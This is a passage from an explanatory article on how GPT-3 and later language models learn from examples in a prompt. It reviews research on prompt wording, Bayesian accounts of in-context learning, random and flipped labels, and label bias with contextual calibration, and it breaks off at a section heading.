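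They tested two mid-sized GPT-3 models, Babbage and Curie, on translating from French to English. They used three kinds of prompt:

- The original format of Brown and colleagues, with its separate wording for zero-shot prompts.
- A "simple colon" prompt: the word "French", a colon and the French sentence, then "English" and a colon on the next line.
- A "master translator" prompt, which presents the French phrase and announces that a masterful translator "flawlessly translates the phrase into English".

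These are their BLEU scores:

| Prompt | Examples | Babbage | Curie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues' format | 0 | 15.9 | 18.7 |
| | 1 | 21.8 | 24.1 |
| | 10 | 25.1 | 27.9 |
| Simple colon | 0 | 23.5 | 33.3 |
| | 1 | 18.0 | 27.6 |
| | 10 | 24.1 | 33.4 |
| Master translator | 0 | 26.5 | 32.9 |

On Curie, both new zero-shot prompts beat ten examples in the original format by at least 5 points. On Babbage, the master translator prompt did slightly better than the ten examples and the colon prompt slightly worse. Adding ten examples to the colon prompt made almost no difference on either model. Adding only one example lowered the score by more than 5 points. Reynolds and McDonell saw from the output that the model had treated the example and the next sentence as parts of the same story.

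Reynolds and McDonell also noticed that when the original zero-shot prompt failed, GPT-3 had often not tried to translate. It wrote more French instead, or blanks and underscores, as if for a student to fill in. As a rough estimate, if every real attempt was as good as Curie's translations with the colon prompt, and every other output scored zero, a drop from 33.3 to 18.7 would mean that about 44% of the outputs were not translations. Reynolds and McDonell predicted that the zero-shot and 64-shot scores would be much closer without such cases, but did not test this.

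#### How far one task can carry the claim

Reynolds and McDonell's comparison with few-shot prompts is weaker than it looks. They used at most ten examples because OpenAI's service did not allow a 64-example prompt. Their rerun of the original format also scored well below the published results, which they attributed to changes in the service or unknown settings.

They also probably compared the models with the wrong published scores, because they assumed that Babbage and Curie had 6.7 and 13 billion parameters. EleutherAI, a research group that builds open language models, later ran OpenAI's models on four standard tests and found that Babbage performed like the 1.3-billion model and Curie like the 6.7-billion one. With the colon prompt and no examples, Curie scored 33.3, which is above the published 6.7-billion score with one example (31.6) and about 3 points below the score with 64 examples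 (36.4).

So a better prompt removed most of the gap between zero-shot and few-shot performance on this translation task. This is good evidence that the published zero-shot score greatly understated GPT-3's ability to translate. Reynolds and McDonell say that simple format changes also improved most of the worst zero-shot prompts in the GPT-3 paper, especially for question answering, but they give scores only for translation.

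French to English is also close to the best case for Reynolds and McDonell's argument, because the web is full of text in both languages and their names are enough to identify the task. It is harder to briefly describe the 77 topics of the banking questions, or the definition of a "neutral" clause in a particular dataset. Reynolds and McDonell accept that examples are the best way to specify some tasks, such as those with an unusual format. Min and colleagues agree that examples mostly locate a task, but go further and call them the easiest and least ambiguous way to do it.

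### In-context learning as Bayesian inference

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) presents a mathematical model of how a language model locates a task. It starts from the fact that the parts of a document are related. For example, a short Wikipedia biography tends to give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation, so a model that has inferred it is reading one can better predict the next word. The paper uses the term "concept" for a hidden property that a whole document shares. Training a model to predict text teaches it to infer concepts, because doing so improves its predictions.

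Now suppose the prompt reads "Albert Einstein was German", then "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", then "Marie Curie was". No biography looks like this, but all three lines fit the concept in which a nationality follows a name. If the model infers that concept, it will answer "Polish". In symbols:

P(answer | prompt) = sum over all concepts of P(answer | concept, prompt) × P(concept | prompt)

The second factor is the model's current belief about which concept it is dealing with. Examples change that belief.

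#### A worked example

Suppose a model has three ideas about what to do after a film review. It can continue the text, name the topic, or judge the sentiment. The prompt has no instruction. Before any examples, the model gives these ideas probabilities of 0.95, 0.04 and 0.01. One example, a review followed by "Positive", has a probability of 0.001 if the document is ordinary running text, 0.05 if it is a list of topics and 0.5 if it is a list of sentiments. (All of these numbers are invented.)

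Bayes' rule says to multiply each starting probability by the probability of the example and then rescale so that the results add up to 1:

| Idea | Before | × Example | = Product | After one example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the text | 0.95 | 0.001 | 0.00095 | 12% |
| Name the topic | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.00200 | 25% |
| Judge the sentiment | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.00500 | 63% |

A second example multiplies the products by the same three numbers again, and sentiment rises to 96%. After three examples it is above 99%.

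The first example has its largest effect on "continue the text", making it 500 times less likely relative to sentiment. Each example makes "name the topic" only 10 times less likely relative to sentiment, so a second example is needed to nearly eliminate it.

To turn these probabilities into scores, suppose the model does each task with the probability given, and is correct 90% of the time when it judges sentiment. If it writes its answers freely, doing any other task produces a wrong answer. If a program instead picks whichever of "Positive" and "Negative" the model gives the higher probability, a model doing the wrong task is still right half the time by chance.

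| Examples | Probability of sentiment | Accuracy, free answers | Accuracy, two permitted labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.9% | 50.4% |
| 1 | 62.9% | 56.6% | 75.2% |
| 2 | 96.1% | 86.5% | 88.4% |
| 3 | 99.6% | 89.6% | 89.8% |
| 4 | 99.96% | 90.0% | 90.0% |

Both columns rise sharply and then level off, although the model's skill at judging sentiment doesn't change. The first example adds 56 points in one column and 25 in the other, so the measured gain depends heavily on how the test limits the answers.

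#### When examples point to the wrong concept

A prompt made of separate examples does not read like a natural document. After "Albert Einstein was German", a biography would normally go on to his occupation, so a jump to Mahatma Gandhi is unlikely under every concept. Xie and colleagues treat these jumps as noise and the content of each example as signal. They proved that if the signal is larger than the noise for every rival concept, the model's prediction becomes the best possible one with enough examples.

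In the film-review case, each example makes sentiment 10 times more likely relative to topic. But if the abrupt transition between two reviews were 20 times less probable in a list of sentiments than in a list of topics, each added example would halve the odds of sentiment against topic, and more examples would make the model more confident in the wrong task. Longer examples help because they add evidence about the task without adding transitions. The inputs provide some of this evidence too, which fits Min and colleagues' finding that unrelated inputs lower the score.

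#### The synthetic test

GPT-3's training text is too messy for testing such a theory, so Xie and colleagues made their own training text. They defined five concepts, each a set of probabilities for moving from one token to the next through hidden states, and generated 1,000 documents totaling about 10 million tokens. They trained small models on these documents and then gave the models prompts with up to 64 examples.

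Accuracy rose with the number of examples and with their length, as the theory predicts. More examples did not improve accuracy when all the training documents shared a single concept, or when the transitions between tokens in training were random. So the models needed training in telling concepts apart. They also failed on prompts built from five concepts that were not in the training data.

In one variant, with 12 concepts and more predictable text, accuracy was lower with a few examples than with none, but recovered as more examples were added. Xie and colleagues suspected that the prompt's unfamiliar structure distracted the models at first, and compared the drop with GPT-3's results on LAMBADA.

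### Instructions in the Bayesian account

The theorem of Xie and colleagues covers only examples. In a post for the Stanford AI Lab blog, Xie and Min suggested that an instruction is another, more direct observation of the concept. Suppose an instruction in the film-review case changes the starting probabilities to 0.60 for continuing the text, 0.10 for naming the topic and 0.30 for judging the sentiment. One example then raises the probability of judging the sentiment to 96%, which took two examples without the instruction.

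*Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* (Nguyen, Jiang and Kong, 2026) measures the value of a task description by the number of examples that would reduce the error equally. Its theory covers a simple problem, predicting a number from five inputs with unknown weights, where a description amounts to a guess at the weights. A very precise description that is certainly about the right task is worth about 106 examples. If there is a 10% chance that it is about some other task, its value falls to 4.7 examples, and making it more precise hardly helps. Adding examples to the prompt can restore most of that value, because they show whether the description applies. With 100 examples already in the prompt, the same uncertain description is worth another 83.5.

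This result suggests why even a clear instruction might do little for a base model. In the text that GPT-3 learned from, an instruction was an unreliable guide to the words after it, so there would be a limit to how much one could help without examples. Nguyen and colleagues did not test GPT-3. They tested six current models on a number-guessing task. When the models answered without first reasoning step by step, none gained even a third as much from the most precise descriptions as an ideal Bayesian would have. With reasoning, four of the six came very close to the ideal predictions.

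### What the Bayesian account leaves out

The theory assumes that the task is one of the concepts in the training data, but GPT-3 could sometimes do tasks that surely were not in that data. The Stanford AI Lab post describes an experiment by Frieda Rong in which GPT-3 learned almost perfectly to label sports as animals and vegetables as sports. Xie and Min suggest that a model might combine familiar operations, such as swapping labels, into a new task, but the theory does not explain how.

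The theory also doesn't account for the model's size or design, since it assumes a model that fits its training data perfectly. In the synthetic test, transformers (GPT-3's type of network) with 12 and 16 layers predicted ordinary text equally well, but the 16-layer model got 84.7% of the prompts right and the 12-layer model 81.2%. Larger versions of GPT-3 also gained more from examples.

There is some direct evidence that models infer hidden concepts. *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-Based Language Models* examined a model's inner workings on reasoning tasks and found that it first identified the hidden concept linking the examples, then used it in the next step. But Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested whether models obey one consequence of Bayes' rule and found that they do not. If a Bayesian learner draws a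 new data point at random from its own predictions, adds it to the data and predicts again, its predictions should stay the same on average. Language models violated this, and their uncertainty did not shrink with more data in the way the rule requires. The researchers concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian. Their result rules out the exact version of the theory, but a model that only roughly narrows down the possible tasks could fail their test and still produce the jump in the film-review table.

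A good fit to a Bayesian curve is also weak support for the theory, because the curve's shape depends on starting probabilities that nobody can observe in GPT-3. In the film-review case, the Bayesian model gives the task a probability close to 1 by the third example, whereas GPT-3's SuperGLUE average was still rising at 32 examples. The theory can explain a long rise by assuming many similar concepts that take many examples to tell apart, but GPT-3 may instead have been learning something about the task itself.

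## Whether the examples teach GPT-3 the task or only identify it

Brown and colleagues did not know whether GPT-3 was learning new tasks from its prompts or recognising tasks from its training. They listed this as a limitation of their paper and described the possible answers as a spectrum. At one end, the training text contained solved examples just like those in the test. Further along, it contained the same task in another format, or only the same general kind of task, such as question answering in a different style. At the other end, GPT-3 learns a new skill from the prompt.

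"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" suggests that the answer varies by task. GPT-3 must have learned to translate during training, but it seemed more likely to have learned from the prompt how to unscramble words and use made-up ones. Using examples to identify a task the model already knows is usually called task recognition, and learning a task from the examples is called task learning. If examples only identify the task, a handful should be enough, wrong labels should do little harm, and no number of examples will help with a task the model cannot already do.

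### Unscrambling words

The best evidence for learning in the GPT-3 paper comes from five tasks in which the model receives a distorted word and has to write the original. These are GPT-3's accuracies on 10,000 words per task:

| Task | Example | Zero-shot | One-shot | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove inserted symbols | s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n → succession | 8.26 | 45.4 | 67.2 |
| Unscramble all but the first two and last two letters | opoepnnt → opponent | 8.91 | 25.9 | 39.7 |
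| Undo a rotation of the letters | lyinevitab → inevitably | 3.66 | 21.7 | 37.9 |
| Unscramble all but the first and last letters | criroptuon → corruption | 2.28 | 8.62 | 15.1 |
| Reverse the letters | stcejbo → objects | 0.09 | 0.48 | 0.44 |

Brown and colleagues concluded that GPT-3 "really does appear to learn these tasks at test time" because it could rarely do them without examples. They also reasoned that tasks this artificial are unlikely to appear in the training text, though they could not confirm that.

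Low zero-shot scores are weak evidence that GPT-3 learns the tasks from examples, because the scores would also be low if the examples only identified the task. All five tasks had the same vague instruction, which did not specify the distortion GPT-3 had to undo. On the four tasks where it improved, the first example accounted for 49% to 63% of the total gain. A single pair such as "lyinevitab" and "inevitably" can show GPT-3 which operation to perform but can hardly teach it how to take words apart and put them back together.

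The tasks may also be less new to GPT-3 than they seem. Its training data probably included anagram puzzles, misspellings and text full of stray symbols, and the answers were English words it had already learned. Its scores partly correlate with how much of the original letter order is kept. GPT-3 did best at removing inserted symbols, where all the letters stay in order. A rotated word keeps its letters in two unbroken runs. Reversing a word leaves no run intact, and with 100 examples GPT-3 got only 44 of the 10,000 reversed words right, four fewer than with one example.

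Reversal is the easiest of the five rules to state, and 100 examples should make the rule clear. If a prompt could teach GPT-3 a new operation on letters, it should have taught this one. GPT-3 may have failed because it processes tokens rather than letters, and Brown and colleagues point out that the tasks require it to break tokens up. Reversing a word may need more access to individual letters than the network has, even with examples in the prompt.

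The rise in accuracy between one example and 100 is harder to explain as recognition of the task. On the rotation task, a single example leaves the rule unclear, because "lyinevitab" could be any scramble of "inevitably", so further examples may only have narrowed down the possibilities. But the rule for removing symbols should be clear after an example or two, and accuracy on that task still rose by 22 points. This is the strongest evidence of learning in the table, although the extra examples may also have made an unusual format more familiar.

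In another test, Brown and colleagues defined invented words and asked GPT-3 to use them. When told that a "Gigamuru" is a Japanese musical instrument, GPT-3 wrote about one that the narrator had received from an uncle and loved to play at home. The word's meaning can only have come from the prompt. But GPT-3 already knew how to write a sentence about an instrument, and the paper gives only a handful of samples and no score.

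### Random and wrong labels

Researchers can't easily establish what the training text contained, so Min and colleagues avoided the question by changing the labels in the prompt. If a model learns a task from the link between each input and its label, breaking that link should lower its score considerably.

They tested six language models, ranging from 774 million parameters to the 175 billion of davinci, the original GPT-3. They ran each model in the usual way, predicting the answer from the input, and in reverse, predicting the input from the answer, which made twelve combinations. The 26 datasets were all classification or multiple-choice tasks, and each prompt held 16 examples. Because GPT-3 was expensive to run, they tested it on only six datasets, three of each type.

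Replacing every label with a random one lowered the scores by 0 to 5 points. The average drop was 2.6 points of macro F1 on classification and 1.7 points of accuracy on multiple choice. In most cases, prompts with randomly labelled examples still did much better than prompts with no examples.

Min and colleagues then deliberately made some or all of the labels wrong, and reported results for the two smaller models, MetaICL and GPT-J, on nine of the datasets. With every label wrong, MetaICL kept 92% of its gain from examples on classification and all of it on multiple choice. GPT-J kept 97% of its gain on multiple choice. On classification it lost nearly 10 points, but still did better than with no examples.

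Other exceptions appear in the details:

- On a dataset of financial news, random labels cost GPT-J nearly 14 points.
- Three of the models, including GPT-J, did no better than guessing on many classification datasets when they predicted labels in the usual way, even with correct examples. Random labels had little to spoil there.
- MetaICL's extra training seems to have encouraged it to ignore the labels. Random labels cost it less than a point.

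They also varied the number of examples, K, using the better of MetaICL and GPT-J for each type of task. Random labels lowered scores by 0.8 to 1.6 points at nearly every K. The one larger drop, 4.4 points on classification with four examples, was probably noise. Scores levelled off early, at about eight examples, with random labels too.

Min and colleagues' results suggest that language models do not learn new tasks from a prompt, if learning means picking up the link between inputs and labels. The models do learn if the term includes adapting to the format, the labels and the kind of input. Min and colleagues also warned that examples may not help on a task if the model has not already absorbed the link between its inputs and labels in training.

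Random labels are a limited test of learning, however. In a task with two labels, about half of the random labels are correct by chance, so the examples favour neither the usual meaning of the labels nor its opposite. A model that can learn from labels but already strongly associates "Positive" with favourable reviews would therefore keep that association. Labels that are all wrong, or that have no prior meaning, are better tests, but Min and colleagues did not report the all-wrong test for GPT-3.

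### Labels with no meaning

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, separated recognition from learning by comparing three kinds of prompt. On the film reviews, they would look like this:

| Prompt | Label after a favourable review | What can help the model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Positive | Recognition and learning |
| Random | Positive or Negative, by chance | Recognition only |
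| Abstract | 1, in a prompt where 1 stands for favourable | Learning only |

The abstract prompts contained no instruction or other hint about the task. Pan and colleagues found that models tended to associate even a label like "0" with "negative", so they reassigned the labels at random for each prompt. A model could therefore work out what "1" meant only from the examples.

They tested all four base GPT-3 models that OpenAI offered to developers, from ada, with about 350 million parameters, up to davinci. They also tested two open model families, LLaMA and OPT. The 16 classification datasets covered sentiment, toxic language, topic or stance, and comparisons of two sentences.

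With random labels, accuracy varied little with model size or the number of examples. Even ada, with eight examples, beat guessing by about 10 points. With abstract labels, small models did poorly regardless of the number of examples, but large models became more accurate with more examples. With 16 examples, davinci did as well with abstract labels as with the correct ones. With 32, the largest models generally did far better with abstract labels than with random ones.

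This is direct evidence that the original GPT-3 could use the link between inputs and labels, and that it did so more as the number of examples grew. It also explains much of what Min and colleagues found. Most of their models had no more than 13 billion parameters and their prompts held 16 examples, and under those conditions most of the benefit of the examples comes from helping the model recognize the task.

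Davinci may have learned only a little in these tests, though. It could probably already tell favourable reviews from unfavourable ones, so it only had to learn that favourable reviews get a 1. Pan and colleagues similarly note that a model might match the pattern in the examples to a concept from its training, which would be an advanced form of recognition. Their results on different tasks fit this reading. With abstract labels, GPT-3 improved more with size on sentiment than on judging whether one sentence implies another, which was hard for it anyway.

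### Flipped labels

A harder test gives the examples labels that contradict their usual meaning. Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, labelled favourable reviews "negative" and unfavourable ones "positive", but scored the answers against the true labels. A model that ignores the examples therefore keeps its usual accuracy, while one that follows them perfectly drops from, for example, 80% to 20%. A score near 50% means the model follows neither the usual meaning of the labels nor the examples.

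They used 16 examples per class and 100 test questions per dataset. The models included the four base GPT-3 models that Pan and colleagues tested, several later OpenAI models, and Google's PaLM, which has up to 540 billion parameters.

When every label in the examples was flipped, the accuracy of the base GPT-3 models fell to about the level of guessing but not clearly below it. The accuracy of text-davinci-002, a later instruction-tuned model from OpenAI, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, so it mostly followed the flipped labels. Instruction tuning probably didn't cause this, because in the PaLM family the accuracy of the base models fell as low as 31%, while the instruction-tuned versions never fell below guessing.

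Flipping the labels reduced the original GPT-3's accuracy to the level of guessing, so the labels did affect its answers. But 32 examples that all contradicted the labels' usual meaning were not enough to make it adopt the new meaning.

Wei and colleagues also replaced the labels with unrelated words such as "foo" and "bar", much as Pan and colleagues used abstract labels. Small models lost much more accuracy from this than large ones. Extra examples also helped large models more, though Wei and colleagues did not run that part of the test on davinci because of the cost.

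The two papers disagree about davinci. Wei and colleagues class it with the small models, which mostly rely on what the labels mean, while Pan and colleagues found that it did as well with abstract labels as with ordinary ones. They disagree partly because their tests differed. Overriding a familiar meaning is harder than learning a label that has none, and Wei and colleagues found that models almost always did better with unrelated labels than with flipped ones. The datasets and prompt wordings also differed.

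Some tasks needed an even larger model. When the labels were "foo" and "bar", PaLM did no better than guessing on RTE with 8 or 62 billion parameters, but did much better with 540 billion. On an invented task, classifying lists of 16 random numbers by a hidden rule, the largest of OpenAI's Codex models, a separate family trained on code, beat guessing by 19 points, and the smaller ones beat it by at most 9. The models could not have learned the hidden rule from their training text, so this gain must have come from the examples.

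### Following the labels from the first example to the last

Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, tested the open models LLaMA, LLaMA-2 and Falcon, not GPT-3. Using open models let them record predictions on nine classification tasks for every number of examples, from zero to as many as fit in the context window.

They also measured log likelihood, the logarithm of the probability the model gives the right label, which is more sensitive than accuracy. Accuracy only measures whether the right label ranked first. If the probability of the right label falls from 0.9 to 0.6, accuracy on a two-label task doesn't change, but the log likelihood falls from −0.11 to −0.51. Log likelihood can therefore show that the labels affect a model's predictions when accuracy cannot.

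Replacing the labels with random ones lowered the log likelihood of the right answer in almost every case where the model had done better than guessing with correct labels, and the drop was larger for longer prompts. For the largest LLaMA-2 model, with 70 billion parameters, the average drop was 0.51 on film reviews and 0.80 on news topics. A drop of 0.51 means that the right answer was about 1.7 times as probable with correct labels as with random ones.

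To rule out prior knowledge, one study used a new dataset of private messages between two of its authors. The models had to identify who wrote each message. The messages could not have been in any training text, and no model could already know how the two people wrote. All but one of the models did better than guessing, and the LLaMA-2 models improved with more examples. A model may know in general how to tell writers apart, but it must have learned from the prompt how to match these two writers to their messages.

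Kossen and colleagues give several reasons Min and colleagues saw so little effect from random labels. Min and colleagues did not measure probabilities, stopped at 16 examples in most tests, used only one model with more than 20 billion parameters, and included tasks on which the models performed close to chance anyway.

In-context learning still differed from ordinary training, which would weigh all the examples equally and, with enough of them, adopt whatever rule they followed. When the labels were flipped, the models learned the new meaning to some extent, but they remained less certain than with normal labels, and this gap stopped shrinking as K grew. An instruction explaining the flip helped at first but did not close the gap. The order of the examples also mattered. When half of them used normal labels and half used flipped ones, the models favoured whichever half came last.

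### Evidence from newer models

Theory initially favoured task recognition. In *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023) proved that a model can learn tasks efficiently from its prompt if its training text was a mixture of hidden tasks. This assumption is close to that of the Bayesian account. They concluded that in this setting the prompt does more to identify a task than to teach it. The theorem does not cover tasks missing from the mixture, such as telling apart messages from two strangers.

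*In-Context Language Learning* (2024) accepts that a skill such as translation comes from training, but adds that models also seem able to infer rules outside a fixed set of skills they already have. In *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) tracked both abilities during training and found that they compete. The stronger the competition, the worse the models did with examples in the prompt.

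Niu, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Illusion or Algorithm?*, used Pythia, a family of open base models, to test whether models only reproduce patterns they memorised. In one task, each example is a string of random tokens followed by the token from a fixed position in the string, and the model has to work out the position. The Pythia models could follow these patterns, which they are very unlikely to have memorised, but they did worse when the tokens were rare. A general rule for copying the second token, for example, would work equally well for any token, so Niu and colleagues concluded that the models had neither memorised the answers nor learned an independent algorithm.

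*Is In-Context Learning Learning?* (de Wynter, 2025) is the largest recent test, with 1.89 million predictions from each of GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral and Phi-3.5. None of these is a base model like GPT-3. The nine tasks used artificial symbols so that knowledge of ordinary language would help little. One task was to decide whether a string of binary digits has an even number of zeros, and another was to check a path through a maze. Prompts contained 0 to 100 examples.

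De Wynter adopts a strict definition of learning. Someone who has learned a task should make few errors on new cases, even when those cases come from a different source than the examples. On that definition the results are mixed:

- Average accuracy peaked at 50 to 100 examples, many more than the few that recognition should need.
- With many examples, replacing the instruction with random words made little or no difference, and neither did changing the order of the examples or the balance of labels.
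- Accuracy suffered when the test cases differed from the examples, and suffered more as the difference grew.
- Closely related tasks differed in average accuracy by as much as 31%.
- Simple methods such as decision trees, trained on the examples, beat the models' average on half of the tasks.

De Wynter concludes that in-context learning is mathematically a form of learning, but not a robust one, because the models pick up statistical regularities in the prompt instead of the rule behind the data. Improvement with more examples therefore does not necessarily show that a model has learned the rule. The model may be copying surface features that the test questions share, and then fail when those features change. De Wynter's tests do not show how far this applies to tasks in ordinary language, where the models could also draw on what they already know.

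The view that examples only identify the task remains common in teaching material. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that examples make a model activate the relevant knowledge in its parameters. This explanation fits translation well, but not the private messages or the strings of random tokens.

### What the tenth and the hundredth example should do

The two accounts make different predictions about longer prompts:

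| Change to the prompt | If examples only identify the task | If examples also teach the task |
|---|---|---|
| Add a tenth example | Almost no gain | A small gain |
| Go from 50 examples to 100 | No gain | A gain, unless the model has already mastered the task |
| Use random labels | A small loss, the same at any K | A loss that grows with K |
| Use labels with no meaning | Accuracy stays near guessing | Accuracy rises with K |

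Whether the examples teach GPT-3 the task or only identify it, the hundredth example adds very little by itself. On symbol removal, GPT-3 gained about 3.3 points on average each time the number of examples doubled between one and 100. If that rate was steady, the tenth example added 3.3 × log₂(10/9), or 0.5 points, and the hundredth added 3.3 × log₂(100/99), or 0.05. No practical test could detect a gain of 0.05 points. Going from 50 examples to 100 would add 3.3 points, which is easy to detect with 10,000 test words.

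Recognition can also produce a slow rise if many similar tasks fit the first few examples, as rotation and scrambling do. The last two rows of the table are therefore better tests than the shape of the curve. GPT-3's results on abstract labels favour learning, since davinci improved with K. But Min and colleagues, Pan and colleagues and Wei and colleagues tested GPT-3 on random or flipped labels with no more than 32 examples, so their results don't show what happens at a hundred. Kossen and colleagues did find a loss that grew with K, but in other models.

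GPT-3's other scores are mixed evidence. Its average RAFT score was about the same with five examples as with 49, which is consistent with the examples only identifying the task, although many of the texts in the longer prompts were cut short. Its accuracy on three-digit addition rose 15 points with examples beyond the first, which fits learning better. Those later examples may have taught GPT-3 something about the procedure or only made it apply a skill it already had more reliably, and accuracy alone is not enough to determine which.

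## When adding examples lowers the score

One example lowered GPT-3's score on LAMBADA, probably because of the unusual prompt format. An example can also lower the score in ordinary classification, for a different reason. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, found that GPT-3 leaned towards certain answers whatever the question was, and that the examples in the prompt could make it lean further. (Tony Zhao led this team. Fei Zhao led the one that later looked for GPT-3's best number of examples.)

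### Three biases in GPT-3's answers

GPT-3 favours labels that appear often in its prompt, which Zhao and colleagues call majority label bias. If three of four film reviews in the prompt are positive, the model will label too many new reviews positive. The bias also affects tasks without fixed labels. On LAMA, a test of facts such as where a person was born, the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 repeated one of the four answers in its prompt 50.2% of the time, although the correct answer was among them only 24.7% of the time.

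Recency bias is a tendency to repeat answers that appear near the end of the prompt. When the prompt held two positive reviews followed by two negative ones, the 2.7-billion-parameter model heavily favoured "Negative", although the labels were balanced. With three positive reviews and then one negative, it answered "Negative" nearly 90% of the time, even though most of the examples were positive. On LAMA, the model overused the first two answers in the prompt by about 8 percentage points each, the third by 14 and the fourth by 16.

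Common token bias comes from the training text, not the prompt, and makes GPT-3 more likely to answer with words that appeared often in training. The DBPedia dataset has 14 equally common topics, but GPT-3 answered "book" 11 times as often as "artist". The more common a topic's name was in general text, the more often GPT-3 tended to choose it (a correlation of 0.67).

All three biases usually raise the probability of certain labels on every item. With one film-review prompt, GPT-3 gave "Positive" a high probability even for many negative reviews. Raising the probability needed to count a review as positive from 0.5 to 0.68 made 94% of the answers correct, so the model could tell the reviews apart despite the bias.

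### How one example can be worse than none

Majority label bias is strongest when a prompt has one example, because the prompt shows only one label. Suppose a task has four equally common labels and the model repeats the example's label on 70% of the items. A quarter of those answers are right by chance. If the model gets half of the remaining items right, its accuracy is 0.7 × 0.25 + 0.3 × 0.5, or 32.5%. If the same model got 45% right without examples, adding the example would lower its accuracy by 12.5 points.

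Zhao and colleagues measured these accuracies on six classification datasets. Each score with examples is an average over five random sets of examples, and the labels within a set were not balanced.

| Dataset | Labels | Parameters | K = 0 | K = 1 | K = 4 | K = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (news topics) | 4 | 2.7 billion | 44.7 | 33.0 | 43.3 | 50.8 |
| | | 175 billion | 43.9 | 62.1 | 61.0 | 79.1 |
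| TREC (types of question) | 6 | 2.7 billion | 31.0 | 24.3 | 25.8 | 29.3 |
| | | 175 billion | 47.4 | 57.7 | 60.2 | 45.6 |
| CommitmentBank | 3 | 2.7 billion | 44.6 | 33.8 | 43.5 | 43.9 |
| | | 175 billion | 30.4 | 50.9 | 45.2 | 59.6 |
| RTE | 2 | 2.7 billion | 44.8 | 49.6 | 44.0 | 49.2 |
| | | 175 billion | 57.8 | 62.9 | 58.7 | 66.2 |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 2 | 2.7 billion | 57.2 | 67.3 | 59.1 | 54.0 |
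| | | 175 billion | 71.6 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 95.6 |
| DBPedia (encyclopedia topics) | 14 | 2.7 billion | 36.0 | 25.9 | 61.0 | 72.6 |
| | | 175 billion | 22.0 | 79.3 | 84.6 | 82.3 |

On four of the six datasets, adding one example lowered the smaller model's accuracy by 7 to 12 points. (The paper's text lists SST-2 among the four, but its figures show the drop on CommitmentBank instead.) With eight examples, the smaller model was still below its zero-shot score on TREC and CommitmentBank, and had fallen below it on SST-2.

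In these tests, one example never lowered the largest model's score, but more examples sometimes did. On TREC, its score fell from 60.2% with four examples to 45.6% with eight, below its zero-shot score. On CommitmentBank, it scored 30.4% zero-shot, compared with 46.4% in the tests of Brown and colleagues, who worded the prompt differently.

### Contextual calibration

Zhao and colleagues proposed a correction that needs no extra labelled data. They measure the bias by asking the model to classify an input with no content, and then remove it from the real answers:

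1. Write the prompt as usual, with its examples.
2. Put a content-free input such as "N/A" where the test item would go. Record the probability of each label, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.
3. Replace "N/A" with the real item and record the label probabilities in the same way.
4. Divide each probability from step 3 by the same label's probability from step 2.
5. Rescale the results so that they add up to 1, and choose the highest.

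In symbols, where p is the probability on the real item and b is the probability on the blank input:

calibrated probability of a label = (p / b) / (sum of p / b over all labels)

Suppose the model gives "Positive" 0.7 and "Negative" 0.3 on the blank input, and 0.6 and 0.4 on a real review:

| Label | Blank input | Real review | Real ÷ blank | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.857 | 0.39 |
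| Negative | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.333 | 0.61 |

Calibration changes the answer from "Positive" to "Negative". The model gave "Positive" a probability above 0.5, but a lower one than it gave with no review to classify, so the review itself was evidence for "Negative". With two labels, calibration amounts to moving the cut-off. Here it moves from 0.5 to 0.7, so a review counts as positive only if the model gives "Positive" a probability above 0.7.

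Contextual calibration resembles the correction that Brown and colleagues used on three multiple-choice datasets, but it puts the blank input after the same examples as the real item, so it also measures the biases those examples cause. One measurement works for every test item, but it has to be repeated whenever the examples or their order change.

The benefit of calibration depends somewhat on the choice of blank input. With one example on SST-2, accuracy was 66.5% without calibration, 69.1% with "the" as the blank input, 74.2% with "N/A" and 79.3% with a string of random letters. For their main results, Zhao and colleagues averaged over three inputs: "N/A", an empty string and the placeholder that BERT uses for a hidden word.

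#### What calibration gained

The paper's headline gain from calibration is 30 points, which matches the largest model's zero-shot improvement on AG News, from 43.9% to 73.9%. Its table shows a larger zero-shot gain on DBPedia, from 22.0% to 59.7%. On zero-shot AG News, the calibrated 2.7-billion-parameter model scored 19 points higher than the uncalibrated 175-billion-parameter model.

For GPT-3's gain from examples, the averages over the six datasets matter more:

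| Largest model, average of six datasets | No examples | Eight examples | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without calibration | 45.5 | 71.4 | 25.9 |
| With calibration | 62.1 | 77.3 | 15.2 |

Calibration helped the zero-shot prompts most, so it reduced the measured gain from examples by about two-fifths. A good part of GPT-3's gain from eight examples on these datasets therefore came from offsetting a bias that a simple division could also offset.

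#### Where calibration failed

Zhao and colleagues write that calibration removed the drop in score from zero examples to one in three of four cases. That is true if the calibrated one-shot score is compared with the uncalibrated zero-shot score. If both are calibrated, the smaller model's score still drops by about 4 points on AG News, 2 on TREC and 17 on CommitmentBank, and rises only on DBPedia.

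Calibration can also lower accuracy, as it did for zero-shot GPT-2 on CommitmentBank, where accuracy fell from 44.6% to 17.9%. The method assumes that a model should give every label equal probability when the input has no content. This suits AG News, where the labels are about equally common, but it may push a model towards neutral answers on CommitmentBank, where few items are neutral. Calibration also slightly lowered the largest model's accuracy on SST-2 and RTE with eight examples, possibly because there was little bias left to remove.

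Calibration also cannot give a model an ability it lacks. After calibration, the smaller model scored about 55% on RTE with eight examples, compared with 50% for guessing.

### The order of the examples

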